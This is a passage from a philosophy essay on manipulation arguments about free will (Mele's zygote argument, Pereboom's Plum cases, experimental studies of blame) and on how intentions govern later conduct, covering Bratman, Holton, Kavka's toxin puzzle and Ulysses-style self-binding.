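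2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, Ernie's zygote did not come to exist in a significantly different way from any normal zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore, determinism rules out freedom and moral responsibility.

If the argument works, compatibilism is false. Mele is undecided about the first premise, which rests on how the story strikes the reader, so he does not accept the conclusion. But Mickelson (2015), in *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, quotes his remark that the argument is a significant part of what stops some people, himself included, from endorsing compatibilism.

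He supports the second premise with a comparison that Kearns (2011) sets out in *Aborting the zygote argument*. The comparison is with another deterministic universe, where blind forces produce an identical zygote in Mary at the same moment and the man who grows from it lives exactly the same life. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) call such a man Bernie. Neither Ernie nor Bernie had any say in what caused his zygote, in the state of the rest of the universe at the time, or in the laws of nature. It is hard to see how a goddess's involvement alone could make one free and the other not.

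### Plum and Sally

Other stories describe a change to someone who is already an adult. De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* begins with one by Derk Pereboom, in which neuroscientists can control Professor Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he starts to think about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill a woman called White. He would not have killed her if they had left him alone.

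Pereboom follows this with three more cases. In the second, neuroscientists create Plum and program him from the start, much as Diana designs Ernie. In the third, his community brings him up very strictly to be egoistic, and in the fourth he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that could affect responsibility, so if Plum is not responsible in the first case, he is not responsible in the fourth.

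Mele's own story of this kind is about Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a man who enjoys killing and who worked hard to become wholehearted about it. Sally wakes up with her memory intact and a surprising desire to kill her neighbour George. She finds that the desire fits her values perfectly, makes a plan, and kills him that afternoon. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his murders but that Sally is not responsible for killing George.

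Philosophers who hold bypassing views explain this judgement by saying that the psychologists went round Sally's capacity to assess and revise her own values. This explanation does not apply to Ernie. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (De Marco, 2022) discusses Mele's version, which excuses an agent who meets four conditions. First, for years her values ruled out even a desire to do what she later did. Second, she was responsible for having those values. Third, a recent change that she did not consent to suddenly reversed them. Fourth, the change left her either unable to act otherwise, in the sense in which Luther said he could do no other, or able to only because of other values it had implanted. Sally meets all four conditions, but Ernie does not meet even the first, because he never had any earlier values for Diana to erase.

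In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) goes further and argues that Plum does not exercise intentional agency at all in Pereboom's first case. He compares the case with a story by Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides to produce the matching movements in his body. The man's body moves as he intended, but only because the neurophysiologist chose to make it do so. Buckareff argues that Plum's decision likewise depends on the intention of a second agent who has the power to ensure the outcome.

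If so, changing an adult in this way produces somebody who does not act on his own intention. But Plum's neuroscientists press their button before he begins to reason, and he still reasons afterwards, though more selfishly than usual. They seem to have altered how he forms his intention rather than come between his intention and his act. In any case, Buckareff sets the zygote argument aside. Nobody takes over any process in Ernie's head when he decides to sell the painting, since Diana finished her work when he was a zygote.

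### Whether the designer's intention matters

Fischer accepts the second premise of the zygote argument and rejects the first. In his story, John and Mary conceive Ernie despite using contraception. Thirty years later, in a deterministic universe, Ernie performs an act and meets whatever conditions compatibilists set for acting freely. Fischer finds it obvious that Ernie's responsibility does not depend on whether his parents were trying to avoid having a child.

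Fischer then changes the story in steps. At first John and Mary just want a baby, then they want a particular kind of baby. Next they believe that having sex at a certain moment will ensure that Ernie performs the act, and finally they intend him to perform it. Fischer sees no stage at which Ernie would stop being responsible. If John and Mary's intention has no effect on his responsibility, it is hard to see why Diana's should.

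In another version, a robot at a fertility clinic implants the zygote if a random-number generator registers 1. Fischer then replaces the robot with Diana, who has got into the clinic and has detailed plans for Ernie. Again, Fischer cannot see what difference this makes to Ernie thirty years later.

John and Mary differ from Diana more than Fischer suggests. They believe something that happens to be true, but they could not have made a different child if this one had been going to keep the painting. Diana could have arranged the atoms differently, and would have done so. If Fischer replies by giving John and Mary the same knowledge and power, they become just like Diana, and anyone who thought her Ernie was not responsible will think the same about theirs.

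Fischer more or less accepts this, and says the two sides have reached a stalemate. He compares it with scepticism about the external world. We may conclude that we know very little if we start from the fact that we can't rule out being brains in vats, but we reach the opposite conclusion if we start from what we obviously know. He thinks the story of Diana gives no strong reason to reject compatibilism, and admits that the story of John and Mary gives no positive reason to accept it.

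Robyn Repko Waller offers compatibilists the opposite reply, accepting that Ernie is not responsible but denying that he is like everybody else. Diana had an effective intention that he perform the act, and nobody had one for Bernie. The general idea behind such replies, as Buckareff describes it, is that the designer has an executive role and the designed agent carries out the designer's plan. This explains why people feel that Ernie is a sort of puppet. But Ernie and Bernie think the same thoughts, have the same self-control and would respond to the same reasons. If Bernie is to blame for breaking his promise to his sister and Ernie is not, the difference is due entirely to what Diana intended thirty years earlier.

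Gideon Yaffe tries to explain what a manipulator takes away from his victim. In one of his examples, somebody locks a child in a dark room to make him docile, while another child grows up in the same conditions by bad luck. If the unlucky child started to develop differently, nothing would stop him, but the manipulator would put the first child back on course. De Marco and Cyr object that manipulators need not be waiting to step in, and could even die as soon as they have finished. Their victims would still seem unfree to many people. Yaffe's defenders could answer that a very powerful designer does all her correcting in advance. Before Diana made Ernie, she took account of everything that might have led him to keep the painting, so she has no need to watch him.

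### When nobody is the designer

We can test whether a designer's will matters by replacing the designer with a natural force. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a woman as kind as Sally. After she goes to bed, a strange electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values in the way that the psychologists changed Sally's. She wakes up, deliberates and kills her neighbour. If Sally is not responsible, it is hard to maintain that Natalie is. But nobody intended Natalie to do anything, so a manipulator's intention cannot be what excuses her. The bypassing view treats both women alike because something suddenly replaced their values without involving their judgement.

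Natalie's case has no manipulator, so it counts against the suspicion that we excuse a manipulated person only because we already blame the manipulator. Mele also suggests changing Ernie's story so that Diana is mad and not responsible for anything. If Ernie still seems not to be responsible, that isn't because we blame Diana instead.

Ernie's counterpart in the natural-force case is Bernie, and the test is much less useful for this pair. Fischer thinks both men are responsible, incompatibilists think neither is, and Waller's reply treats them differently. The bypassing view is no help here either, because neither man had capacities to bypass when his zygote came into existence. So the natural-force cases show that a changed adult can lack responsibility without any designer, but not that a designer's intention never makes a difference.

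Xiaofei Liu disputes even the first of these results. He imagines a machine nobody designed, whose random radio signals give Plum his character and influence how he thinks throughout his life. Plum still thinks like an ordinary person. Liu argues that this Plum is no different from anybody else in a deterministic universe and is therefore responsible for killing White. De Marco replies that Plum's responsibility depends on what the signals do. If they suddenly reverse values Plum has had for years, he is in the same position as Natalie, and a bypassing view can excuse him without excusing ordinary people, whose values do not usually change like that. De Marco's reply seems right, and it suggests that Liu's original story is closer to Bernie's than to Natalie's.

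### Starting from the ordinary case

Pereboom reasons from the manipulated Plum to the ordinary one, while Michael McKenna, as De Marco and Cyr explain, reasons in the opposite direction. He argues that someone who is undecided about compatibilism should also be undecided about whether an ordinary man in a deterministic world is responsible for a murder. If no two neighbouring cases differ in any relevant way, she should be just as undecided about the Plum whose brain the neuroscientists control. McKenna adds that people sometimes change radically without planning to, as new parents and religious converts report, and that our ordinary intuitions may be unreliable in cases as strange as Plum's.

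The reversal weakens Pereboom's argument, but it gives a firm judgement no more weight than the absence of one. Someone who feels sure that the manipulated Plum is not responsible, and has no idea about the ordinary Plum, has some reason to judge the ordinary Plum the same way. McKenna's reply is most convincing to people who were never very sure about the manipulated Plum. It is also more convincing about Ernie than about the first Plum, because nobody has interfered with Ernie's reasoning and he may look like an ordinary man from the beginning.

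### What takes away Ernie's freedom

Kearns asks why Ernie is supposed to be unfree. If the reason is determinism alone, only people who are already incompatibilists will accept the first premise. If the reason is determinism together with Diana's design, then Ernie differs from ordinary people, who have no designer, and the second premise is false.

The remaining possibility is that Ernie's design is enough to make him unfree without determinism. Kearns tests this by putting Ernie in a universe that is not deterministic, where every few seconds there is a small chance that a feature of his zygote will incapacitate him. This never happens, and he does everything Diana planned. If Ernie is unfree in this story, his design may be the reason. But Mele's comparison with Bernie relied on the past and the laws of nature fixing everything both men did, and in this universe they don't. So even if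 design takes away freedom, we would still need a reason to think that determinism without a designer does the same.

In later versions of the argument, Mele asserts that Ernie is not responsible but avoids saying why. Mickelson argues that this makes the conclusion too strong. The premises show at most that nobody in a deterministic universe is free. It does not follow that determinism prevents them from being free, just as the fact that nobody can draw a square circle on a Tuesday does not mean that the day prevents it.

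Mickelson says the argument needs a further premise to show that determinism is to blame, namely that determinism best explains Ernie's lack of freedom. She thinks a better explanation may be constitutive luck, meaning that Ernie did not make himself the kind of person he is, at least not in the way full responsibility might require. If that is why he is not free, then nobody is free in any universe, whatever its laws of nature.

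Mickelson is right about the logic, but this doesn't help compatibilists much, because the weaker conclusion still contradicts their view. They have a better reply to her alternative explanation, since it requires people to have created themselves. List rejected this kind of requirement in his account of free will, and it would excuse Diana as much as Ernie unless she had created herself.

### Agents with no past

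Ernie has thirty years to examine his values before he sells the painting, but Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, considers agents who have had no time at all. One is Athena, who magically comes into existence as a fully formed mind, with beliefs, desires and values, and can immediately give up any of these values. Mele thinks that if she could exist, she could be responsible for the first thing she did. In that case, not every agent would need a history of acting to be responsible.

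Mele does not claim that Athena is possible. On Donald Davidson's view, a being that appeared in this way would at first have no thoughts, because its states would have no history connecting them to anything in the world. Mele therefore also describes "minutelings", beings that can live for no more than a minute. To make one, scientists grow a cloned human body, keep it unconscious for years while exercising its muscles, and then give it a copy of a real person's psychology, including false memories. Mele imagines a minuteling and a normal person with the same psychology in exactly similar situations that call for a moral decision.

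Mele takes no position on whether the minuteling is responsible for its decision. He prefers a negative condition on responsibility, which rules out a history like Sally's but does not require an agent to have any history. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza have defended a positive condition, which requires a responsible agent to see himself as someone whose choices have effects and whom others can fairly praise or blame, and to have come to see himself like this in an appropriate way.

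Against this, Mele tells a story about Phil, a kind man who believes for philosophical reasons that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons give him the opposite belief overnight. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and now thinks he deserves some credit for it. Mele doubts that most readers would deny him all credit just because of where this belief came from. Unlike in Sally's case, the surgeons did not change Phil's kindness. Comparing the two cases suggests that an implanted attitude undermines responsibility more because it displaces the character a person has developed for herself than because it came from outside.

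### What people say about manipulated agents

The first premise of the zygote argument rests on an intuition, so it matters who has such intuitions and what affects them. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw report five studies in which Americans recruited online read stories and rated how much they agreed with statements about blame.

In the first study, 78 people read about industrial workers who run short of food, raid a village and kill innocent people. In one version, the government destroys farm machinery and food stores so that the workers will attack. In the other, it destroys them by accident. Neither version suggests that the workers know what the government intended. Readers blamed the workers less if the government had planned the raid, with an average rating of 4.35 instead of 5.32, a moderate effect (*d* = 0.62).

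In the second study, 334 people read stories in which the government planned a raid on a particular village. In half the stories, the workers attacked a different village. Readers blamed the workers less when they attacked the village the government had chosen (3.89 versus 4.27), though the effect was small (*d* = 0.22). They blamed the government equally in both versions. The stories also differed in whether the government knew what the workers would do, so the study does not completely separate the effect of intention from the effect of foresight.

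The other three studies tested explanations. In the third, with 123 people, readers agreed more that the government made or caused the workers to attack if it had intended the raid (5.02 against 3.98). The fourth, run in two parts with 189 and 405 people, added three new stories and tested whether readers blamed the workers less because they shifted the blame to the government. The drop in blame was associated with the belief that the government had made the workers do it, but not with how badly readers thought the government had behaved.

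In the last study, 300 participants again blamed the person who did the harm less when somebody else had intended the act (4.20 against 5.15). They did not think the situation had put him under more pressure, but they were much more likely to say that the other party had *made* him act (5.27 against 3.51). Phillips and Shaw conclude that people see the agent as controlled from a distance when what he does matches somebody else's plan.

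This is plausible, although the evidence that readers make the judgments in this order is weaker than the evidence that they blame the workers less. The same people usually gave both ratings, and someone who has already decided to excuse the workers may then look for somebody who made them do it. When Phillips and Shaw compared the two orders in their third study, the order they favour was only just statistically significant, and the reverse order narrowly missed significance.

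Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, separated the different things a manipulator does. Their first experiment had 480 participants and used six stories. In one, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a drugged pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, so he jumps up and deliberately knocks the table over, and a man called Cedric falls and dies. In the contrasting version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric to avoid being scalded by the coffee.

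Participants rated the businessman, or his counterpart in another story, from 1 to 7 on causation, free will, responsibility and blame, and Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings. The drugged killer scored 3.52 and the killer startled by an accident scored 5.74. In the next three experiments, the second person's rating did not change significantly when the first cause was merely a human being, merely acted on purpose, or merely foresaw what the second person would do. This makes it somewhat less likely that foresight explains the results of Phillips and Shaw's second study.

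The last three experiments varied what the first person intended. These are the average ratings of a second person who intended the death:

| What the first person did | What the comparison person did | Ratings of the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Intended the second person's action, but not the death | Only foresaw that action | 5.47 and 5.83 |
| Intended the death and changed the second person's surroundings | Intended the action and only foresaw the death | 4.87 and 5.44 |
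| Intended the death and bypassed the second person's mind | Intended the death and changed the second person's surroundings | 3.63 and 5.42 |

Bypassing made by far the largest difference. Murray and Lombrozo count a case as bypassing when the person's action does not depend in the usual way on his own beliefs, desires and deliberation, for instance because somebody implanted the desire to kill. This resembles Sally's case more than Ernie's, because Ernie's desire for a workshop grew out of the rest of his life. We might therefore expect people to blame Ernie a little less than Bernie but a good deal more than Sally.

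None of these stories is about a person designed from conception, so that is only a guess. Murray and Lombrozo mention an earlier study by Adam Feltz that came closer, because it included a version of Plum whom someone had genetically programmed. Participants gave significantly different answers about all four of Pereboom's cases, and they excused Plum less if a brain tumour had influenced him than if a person had.

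Results like these are a problem for anyone who claims that the "no difference" premises are common sense, since most people apparently do see a difference. But they can't establish that the difference is real. The workers faced the same hunger whether or not the government had planned it, and readers may be wrong to excuse them because somebody else had a plan. A defender of Waller's reply could say that readers have correctly noticed who was in control, while Fischer could say that they have mistaken a coincidence between two intentions for control. More surveys would not decide which of them is right. The ratings also don't show whose intentions the workers acted on, because the workers' decision to raid the village is a premise of the stories.

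### Ernie's intentions and Diana's

Ernie could have an intention without being responsible for acting on it. Young children intend to hide biscuits under the bed before they are fully responsible for anything, and Sally certainly intends to kill George. Mele relies on the same distinction when he discusses the minuteling. He accepts that it makes a decision but is undecided about whether it is responsible for that decision.

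Ernie meets Bratman's criteria for intending to sell the painting. He works out how to ship it, turns down a museum that wants to borrow it, and does not reconsider each time his sister calls. The zygote argument requires him to have intentions like this. If he were a puppet moved by Diana's strings, he would not meet the compatibilist's conditions for acting freely, so his lack of freedom would be no objection to compatibilism.

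Ernie's intention also differs from Diana's. He sells the painting to pay for a workshop, while she made him so that it would leave the country. He may never have heard of her, and she may not care about workshops. They both intend the sale, but for different reasons, like Joseph's brothers and God. So even if the first premise of the zygote argument is true, it does not show that Ernie has only a derived intention.

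A person can also form his own intention in response to a desire that someone else implanted. De Marco discusses Mele's example of Carl, who has resolved not to eat snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator uses subliminal messages to make him want one, and he gives in about 5% of the time. Carl decides whether to act on the desire, and even when he gives in, he could have resisted.

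Diana left Ernie no such room. Kearns follows Mele's change to the story, in which she plans everything Ernie ever does, not only the sale. If she also fixed every intention behind his actions, Ernie still has intentions of his own, but they can never conflict with hers or override them. Suppose he hears about her and resolves to defy her by keeping the painting. Then she meant him to make that resolution and to abandon it before the collector arrived. His defiance is part of her plan, just as a villain's scheme is part of a novelist's plot.

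In Mele's original story, Diana cares only about the event thirty years later. She can calculate that Ernie will take up fencing at twenty-five without intending him to, just as Bob set fire to his garage without intending to burn Alice's car. Ernie can therefore intend to fence even though his creator never intended it. His intention still doesn't conflict with her plan, because she would not have made this zygote if fencing would have interfered with it.

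Ernie's intentions can conflict with Diana's only if her control over him is incomplete. In Kearns's second story, it is incomplete only because Ernie could become incapacitated, and that isn't enough for a conflict. If he collapses before the sale, he prevents what Diana intended without acting on any intention of his own, as a machine might by breaking down.

Suppose instead that whether Ernie sells the painting or gives it to his sister is not determined until the moment he decides. Diana has made him fond of money and is confident that he will sell. If he gives it to his sister, he acts on his own intention and overrides Diana's, just as Nora overrode her parents' when she left the farm. If he sells it, he does what Diana intended, though she did not guarantee that he would.

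It would also be much harder to say that this Ernie is not responsible. De Marco and Cyr know of only one original design case in which the agent's choice is open in this way. They point out that it is hard to construct one in which the agent meets the usual incompatibilist conditions for freedom and still seems not to be responsible. It is easier with adults like Sally, because the manipulators can destroy the character she already had and leave her a choice between two murders.

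## How an intention governs an agent's later conduct

Nora decides at nineteen to become a physician, but she can't practise until her late twenties. In the meantime, her parents ring her every harvest, her savings run low and she fails an anatomy exam. She overrides her parents' intention only if she acts on her own intention, so her decision has to last through those years.

### From the decision to the act

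On Bratman's account, Nora's decision settles the question of what to become, but she still has to work out the means. If her student loan falls through, she applies for a scholarship, because someone who intends an end normally looks for new means when the old ones fail.

In this way, a decision can shape an act years later. By the time Nora starts at the hospital, she has arranged so much of her life around the job that turning up is the obvious thing to do. Bratman adds that when an agent sees that it is time to act, its earlier intention normally controls what it does. If he plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will at least try to take one.

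It is less obvious why an earlier decision *should* have this influence. Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, points out that forming an intention seems to make it rational to follow through later, even if the person would drop the intention on reconsidering it. Yet one would expect her judgment when she acts to settle what is rational for her to do. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given what the agent knows at the time. If so, Nora's decision at nineteen has no weight of its own at twenty-five and should last only as long as the reasons behind it.

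### When it is rational to reconsider

Bratman thinks Davidson's comparison is misleading because reconsidering takes time, and the agent may already have built other plans on the old one. In his example, he has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. If he arrives to find that the tickets cost more than he expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby, he has some reason to reconsider. If he learned that he could not get into the theatre at all, he would have to reconsider, since nobody can rationally intend what they believe they can't do. If he learned something else in the play's favour, he would not need to.

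Where the new information only gives him some reason to think again, Bratman asks whether he would change his mind if he did, and whether the change would be worth the trouble. Reconsidering pays only if

benefit of switching > cost of reconsidering

Suppose he would enjoy the quartet slightly more, but would miss the first movement while he worked out how to meet his friends afterwards. It is then reasonable for him to keep to his earlier decision to go to the theatre, even though he would have picked the quartet if choosing from scratch. Davidson's comparison leaves out the effect of that earlier decision.

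People can't calculate every time whether to reconsider an intention, because the calculation also takes time. They mostly rely on habits, which Bratman judges by how well they serve the agent's rational desires in the long run. If a habit serves those desires well enough, an agent who follows it and doesn't reconsider is being reasonable. Such habits also help others rely on the agent. We are more willing to arrange lunch with a friend who rarely cancels. A writer or medical student who knows she won't give up at every difficulty can also justify the sacrifices she has to make at the start.

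Bratman's theory resembles rule utilitarianism, which judges acts by rules and rules by their consequences, and it faces an objection that J. J. C. Smart made to rule utilitarianism. Suppose someone follows a rule only because following it generally has good results. If she can see that breaking it this once would be better and still follows it, Smart says she is worshipping the rule. Nora would likewise be worshipping a habit if she stayed in medicine only because sticking to plans generally has good results, when leaving would obviously be better even after weighing the drawbacks. Bratman therefore restricts his theory by requiring an agent to reconsider when it is obvious to her that changing course would be worth it and she has no special reason to distrust her own judgement.

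The restriction is sensible when the agent has learned something new. It helps less when the agent is tempted, because giving in may seem obviously better at the time.

### Temptation and regret

Suppose Nora plans on Monday to study on Friday evening. On Friday her friends ask her to go out, and at that moment she would rather go. She has learned nothing new, since she knew on Monday that they would ask. She also knows that on Saturday she will wish she had studied.

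Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) describe two simple policies for such cases. Under sophistication, an agent should do whatever she ranks highest when the time comes, and should plan accordingly, so Nora goes out. Under strong resolution, she should follow the ranking she had when she made the plan, so Nora studies. The notes object that strong resolution makes too little of her agency on Friday, as though she were a machine locked into its plan. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, reports that Bratman rejects sophistication because it can't explain why people should sometimes keep to a plan against their present preference, and strong resolution because it leaves them unable to respond to a new assessment of their options.

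Bratman's alternative, in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, is a no-regret condition. It looks at how the agent would feel when the plan is over, and it has two halves:

- If she stuck with the plan, she would be glad that she had.
- If she gave it up, she would regret it.

Nora's Friday evening meets both halves of the condition, so she has a reason to study regardless of what she prefers at seven o'clock. If she would be equally content on Saturday whether or not she had studied, the condition would give her no reason to turn her friends down.

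In *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, Hinchman argues that an agent should want to avoid a different regret, that of looking back and asking how she could ever have trusted her intention. This seems to describe long plans better than short ones. At forty, Nora might be glad she became a physician, since she happened to meet her husband at the hospital, and still wonder why she trusted a decision she made after watching one television series.

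The no-regret condition also faces a difficulty when somebody else has shaped what the agent will regret. Suppose that at sixteen Nora had planned to stay on the farm, and that her parents had taught her to feel guilty about any other life. She would regret leaving and be glad if she stayed, so her plan would meet the condition just because her upbringing had worked. A defender of the condition could discount any regret that would disappear once she understood where it came from, but neither half of the condition includes this exception.

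### Resolutions

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat desires she expects to have later. Nora's plan to study is a resolution if she made it because she knew her friends would invite her out.

Holton thinks a weak-willed person is someone who gives up her resolutions too easily, whereas philosophers have traditionally said that she acts against her own judgement of what is best. He imagines a man who is convinced he should stop eating meat but still eats it. The man is weak-willed if he has repeatedly vowed to stop and gives in every time he sees a rare steak. If he has never intended to stop, his behaviour is odd, but he isn't weak-willed. Keeping a resolution can also be a fault. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, would be stubborn to carry on if she were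 desperately thirsty after one day.

Holton thinks people keep resolutions mainly by refusing to reconsider them, though they can still think about them. A smoker who is trying to stop has to notice whether she has picked up a cigarette, and she can remind herself why she is stopping. Holton calls this rehearsal and compares it to inspecting the bolts of a sluice gate without taking them out. If she reconsiders, she suspends the resolution while she decides whether to keep it, and a suspended resolution is unlikely to survive a strong temptation. She may be unable to keep the thought of a cigarette out of her mind, but she can stop herself from going through the several steps it takes to change a resolution. Similarly, it is almost impossible to obey an instruction not to think of the number two, but easy to obey one not to do a long multiplication.

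Holton's evidence includes Walter Mischel's experiments with young children. A child could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait for an adult to come back and get two. Children waited less well when they could see either the single cookie or the pair. Some of those who waited covered their eyes or sang, and one took a nap. Some quietly repeated from time to time that they were waiting for two cookies, which is rehearsal in Holton's sense. The experiments support his advice not to dwell on the alternative, though a child who falls asleep isn't strictly refusing to reconsider.

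Holton also argues that willpower is a separate faculty, which tires like a muscle. In one experiment, people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on a set of puzzles. He warned that this research was recent and open to other interpretations. Later replication attempts, each run across many laboratories, found little or no effect.

Resolutions also raise a problem about reasons. Suppose a young smoker wants to stop soon, and one more cigarette will do her hardly any harm. It is reasonable for her to smoke this morning if she has resolved to stop next week, but not if she has resolved to stop today. She seems to have created a reason just by making a decision, which Bratman calls bootstrapping and rejects. Holton replies that her resolution gives her a reason not to *reconsider*, rather than a reason not to smoke. If she reopens the question, the resolution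 is only one consideration among many, and she may reasonably decide to smoke. A great deal then depends on whether she reopens it, but that seems right for someone whose judgement is likely to be worse when a cigarette is in front of her.

In his later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton describes a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and a second-order intention about the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can affect the second as easily as the first. An invitation that can change Nora's mind about studying can also change her mind about standing firm. The objection is serious if Nora has to argue herself into standing firm on Friday evening, but less so if not reconsidering has become a habit by then.

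### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which you would benefit from having an intention but not from acting on it. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by ten tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind afterwards.

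This looks like an easy way to get rich, until you think about it before midnight:

1. By tomorrow afternoon, the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that.
2. You will therefore have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to.
3. You know this now, so if you are thinking clearly, you expect that you won't drink it.
4. You can't intend to drink it while expecting to decide against it.

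Someone who plans tonight to change her mind after breakfast doesn't intend to drink the toxin. At most, Kavka says, she intends to intend to drink it. Gritting her teeth and muttering "I will drink that toxin" won't give her the intention either. Mele complains in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that most discussions cover only whether the intention would be rational, when the puzzle also raises questions about intending itself.

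David Gauthier answers that you should judge the plan as a whole. If you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness, forming the intention and drinking the toxin leaves you $990,000 better off than never adopting the plan. If you can adopt the plan only by being ready to carry it out, Gauthier thinks it is rational to be ready, and then to drink. Edward McClennen recommends a similar policy, which he calls resolute choice, and argues that Bratman should accept it. Bratman says that plans help people coordinate with their future selves, and here the person who forms the intention tonight needs their future self to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon.

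Bratman denies that it is rational to drink the toxin. Drinking in the afternoon would cause you $10,000 worth of pain and gain you nothing. His restriction covers this case because you can plainly see that you would do better to change course. The no-regret condition gives the same result. If you left the toxin alone, you would end the day healthy, with the money and nothing to regret.

Gauthier is right that a person who could be resolute in this way would be richer. That makes it useful to be such a person, but someone holding the glass in the afternoon can accept this and still see no point in drinking. Holton draws on both sides. He agrees with Bratman that you should change your mind if you reconsider in the afternoon, but he finds it harder to say whether you should reconsider at all, because the intention is a resolution against a desire you expected, yet it no longer has a purpose.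 He imagines a world where a perverse god gives the necessities of life only to people who intend to suffer pointlessly afterwards. Parents there would sensibly bring up their children never to reconsider such intentions. We don't get such offers, so we have no such habit to rely on.

Similar cases do occur. Suppose Nora's father agrees to bale a neighbour's hay this week if the neighbour helps him with his own next week. Once the neighbour's hay is in, he has no reason to help if he is purely selfish, and if Nora's father foresees this, he won't start. Both would be better off if the neighbour were known as a man who doesn't reconsider such decisions, and Holton thinks it would be rational for him to become one.

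Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control. Reasons constrain what people can intend, much as evidence constrains what they can believe. This limits what a creator can obtain by rewarding an intention. Suppose Nora's parents offer to pay her fees if, on the day they pay, she sincerely intends to come back and farm after she qualifies. They ask for no promise and will never mention it again. If she has no reason to come back, she can say that she intends to, but she can't form the intention just because she needs the money, so her parents would have to give her a reason to *farm*.

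Bratman suggests that someone who designs a planning machine may build in whatever strategy for reconsidering intentions works best over the long run, including a resolute one that would lead the machine to drink the toxin. Smart's objection doesn't arise for the designer, who chooses the strategy but doesn't have to act on it in the afternoon. But Bratman applies the objection to any agent that seeks reasons both for its rules and for its particular acts, so it would apply to the machine, as it does to a person, if the machine began to ask why it should drink.

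### Ulysses and the mast

Self-binding means making one's own later conduct more fixed, and an intention is only one way to do it. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the episode in Homer's *Odyssey* in which Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear the song and survive, so he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs to be released. Elster reserves the term "binding oneself" for cases like this, in which the agent starts a process in the outside world that makes a later choice more likely, so merely deciding to sail on wouldn't qualify.

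The ropes work even though Ulysses changes his mind. When he hears the song, he intends to go to the Sirens and struggles to get free, but his earlier intention prevails because he has removed the option of leaving. A sailor who heard the song and had only resolved to row past could have turned the boat round at any moment. If he rowed on, he would still be acting on his own intention.

Some outside arrangements leave every option open but change the consequences. In Kavka's story, your son suggests that you sign away all your money to your least favourite political party if you don't drink the toxin, or hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. Either arrangement would solve the puzzle by giving you an excellent reason to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon, so you could intend tonight to do it. But your daughter reads the contract and finds that it rules out such arrangements.

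Ropes are more reliable than a resolution, but they can't respond to circumstances. If the ship caught fire, a sailor at the oars could reconsider, while Ulysses would need someone to untie him. It also matters who chose the constraint. Nora's parents would limit her options in a similar way if they spent her college fund to keep her at home, but that would be their choice, whereas Ulysses asked for the ropes himself.

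When a maker supplies an agent's habits, it is harder to say whether the maker or the agent binds the agent to a plan. Suppose Nora's uncle wants his robot to stay near the henhouse all night. He could chain it there, or he could leave it free to go but build it so that it rarely reconsiders a plan once it has made one. The robot could then stay because of its own plan, though the uncle decided how firmly it would hold to its plans. Nora didn't choose her first habits either. Her parents wanted a farmer who would not give up in a wet summer, so they made her finish every job she started. The same habit now helps her override their intention by keeping her in medical school.

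### How far intentions change behaviour

McDermott and colleagues (2016) cite an average correlation of 0.53 between people's intentions and their later behaviour, so intentions account statistically for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. But this correlation doesn't prove that intentions cause behaviour. For example, people who already exercise may intend to continue but do so out of habit.

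Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, reviewed experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or comparison group and in which the treatment significantly strengthened people's intentions. In 47 such tests, a change in intention of *d* = 0.66 led to a change in behaviour of *d* = 0.36, where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen person from the treated group would have a stronger intention than one from the comparison group about 68% of the time, and would do more of the behaviour about 60% of the time. Both figures would be 50% if the treatment had no effect.

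Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, set this result beside later reviews, including one by Rhodes and Dickau from 2012.

| Review | Number of tests or studies | Change in intention (*d*) | Change in behaviour (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Webb and Sheeran, where intentions did not change significantly | 15 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
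| Rhodes and Dickau, physical activity only | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues, physical activity or healthy eating | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The 15 tests in the second row suggest that these treatments also affect behaviour in ways other than changing intentions, for instance by making people more confident. These other effects probably account for some of the 0.36. Still, treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more (*r* = 0.57). Changing what people intend does seem to change what they do, but much less than it would if people always did what they intended.

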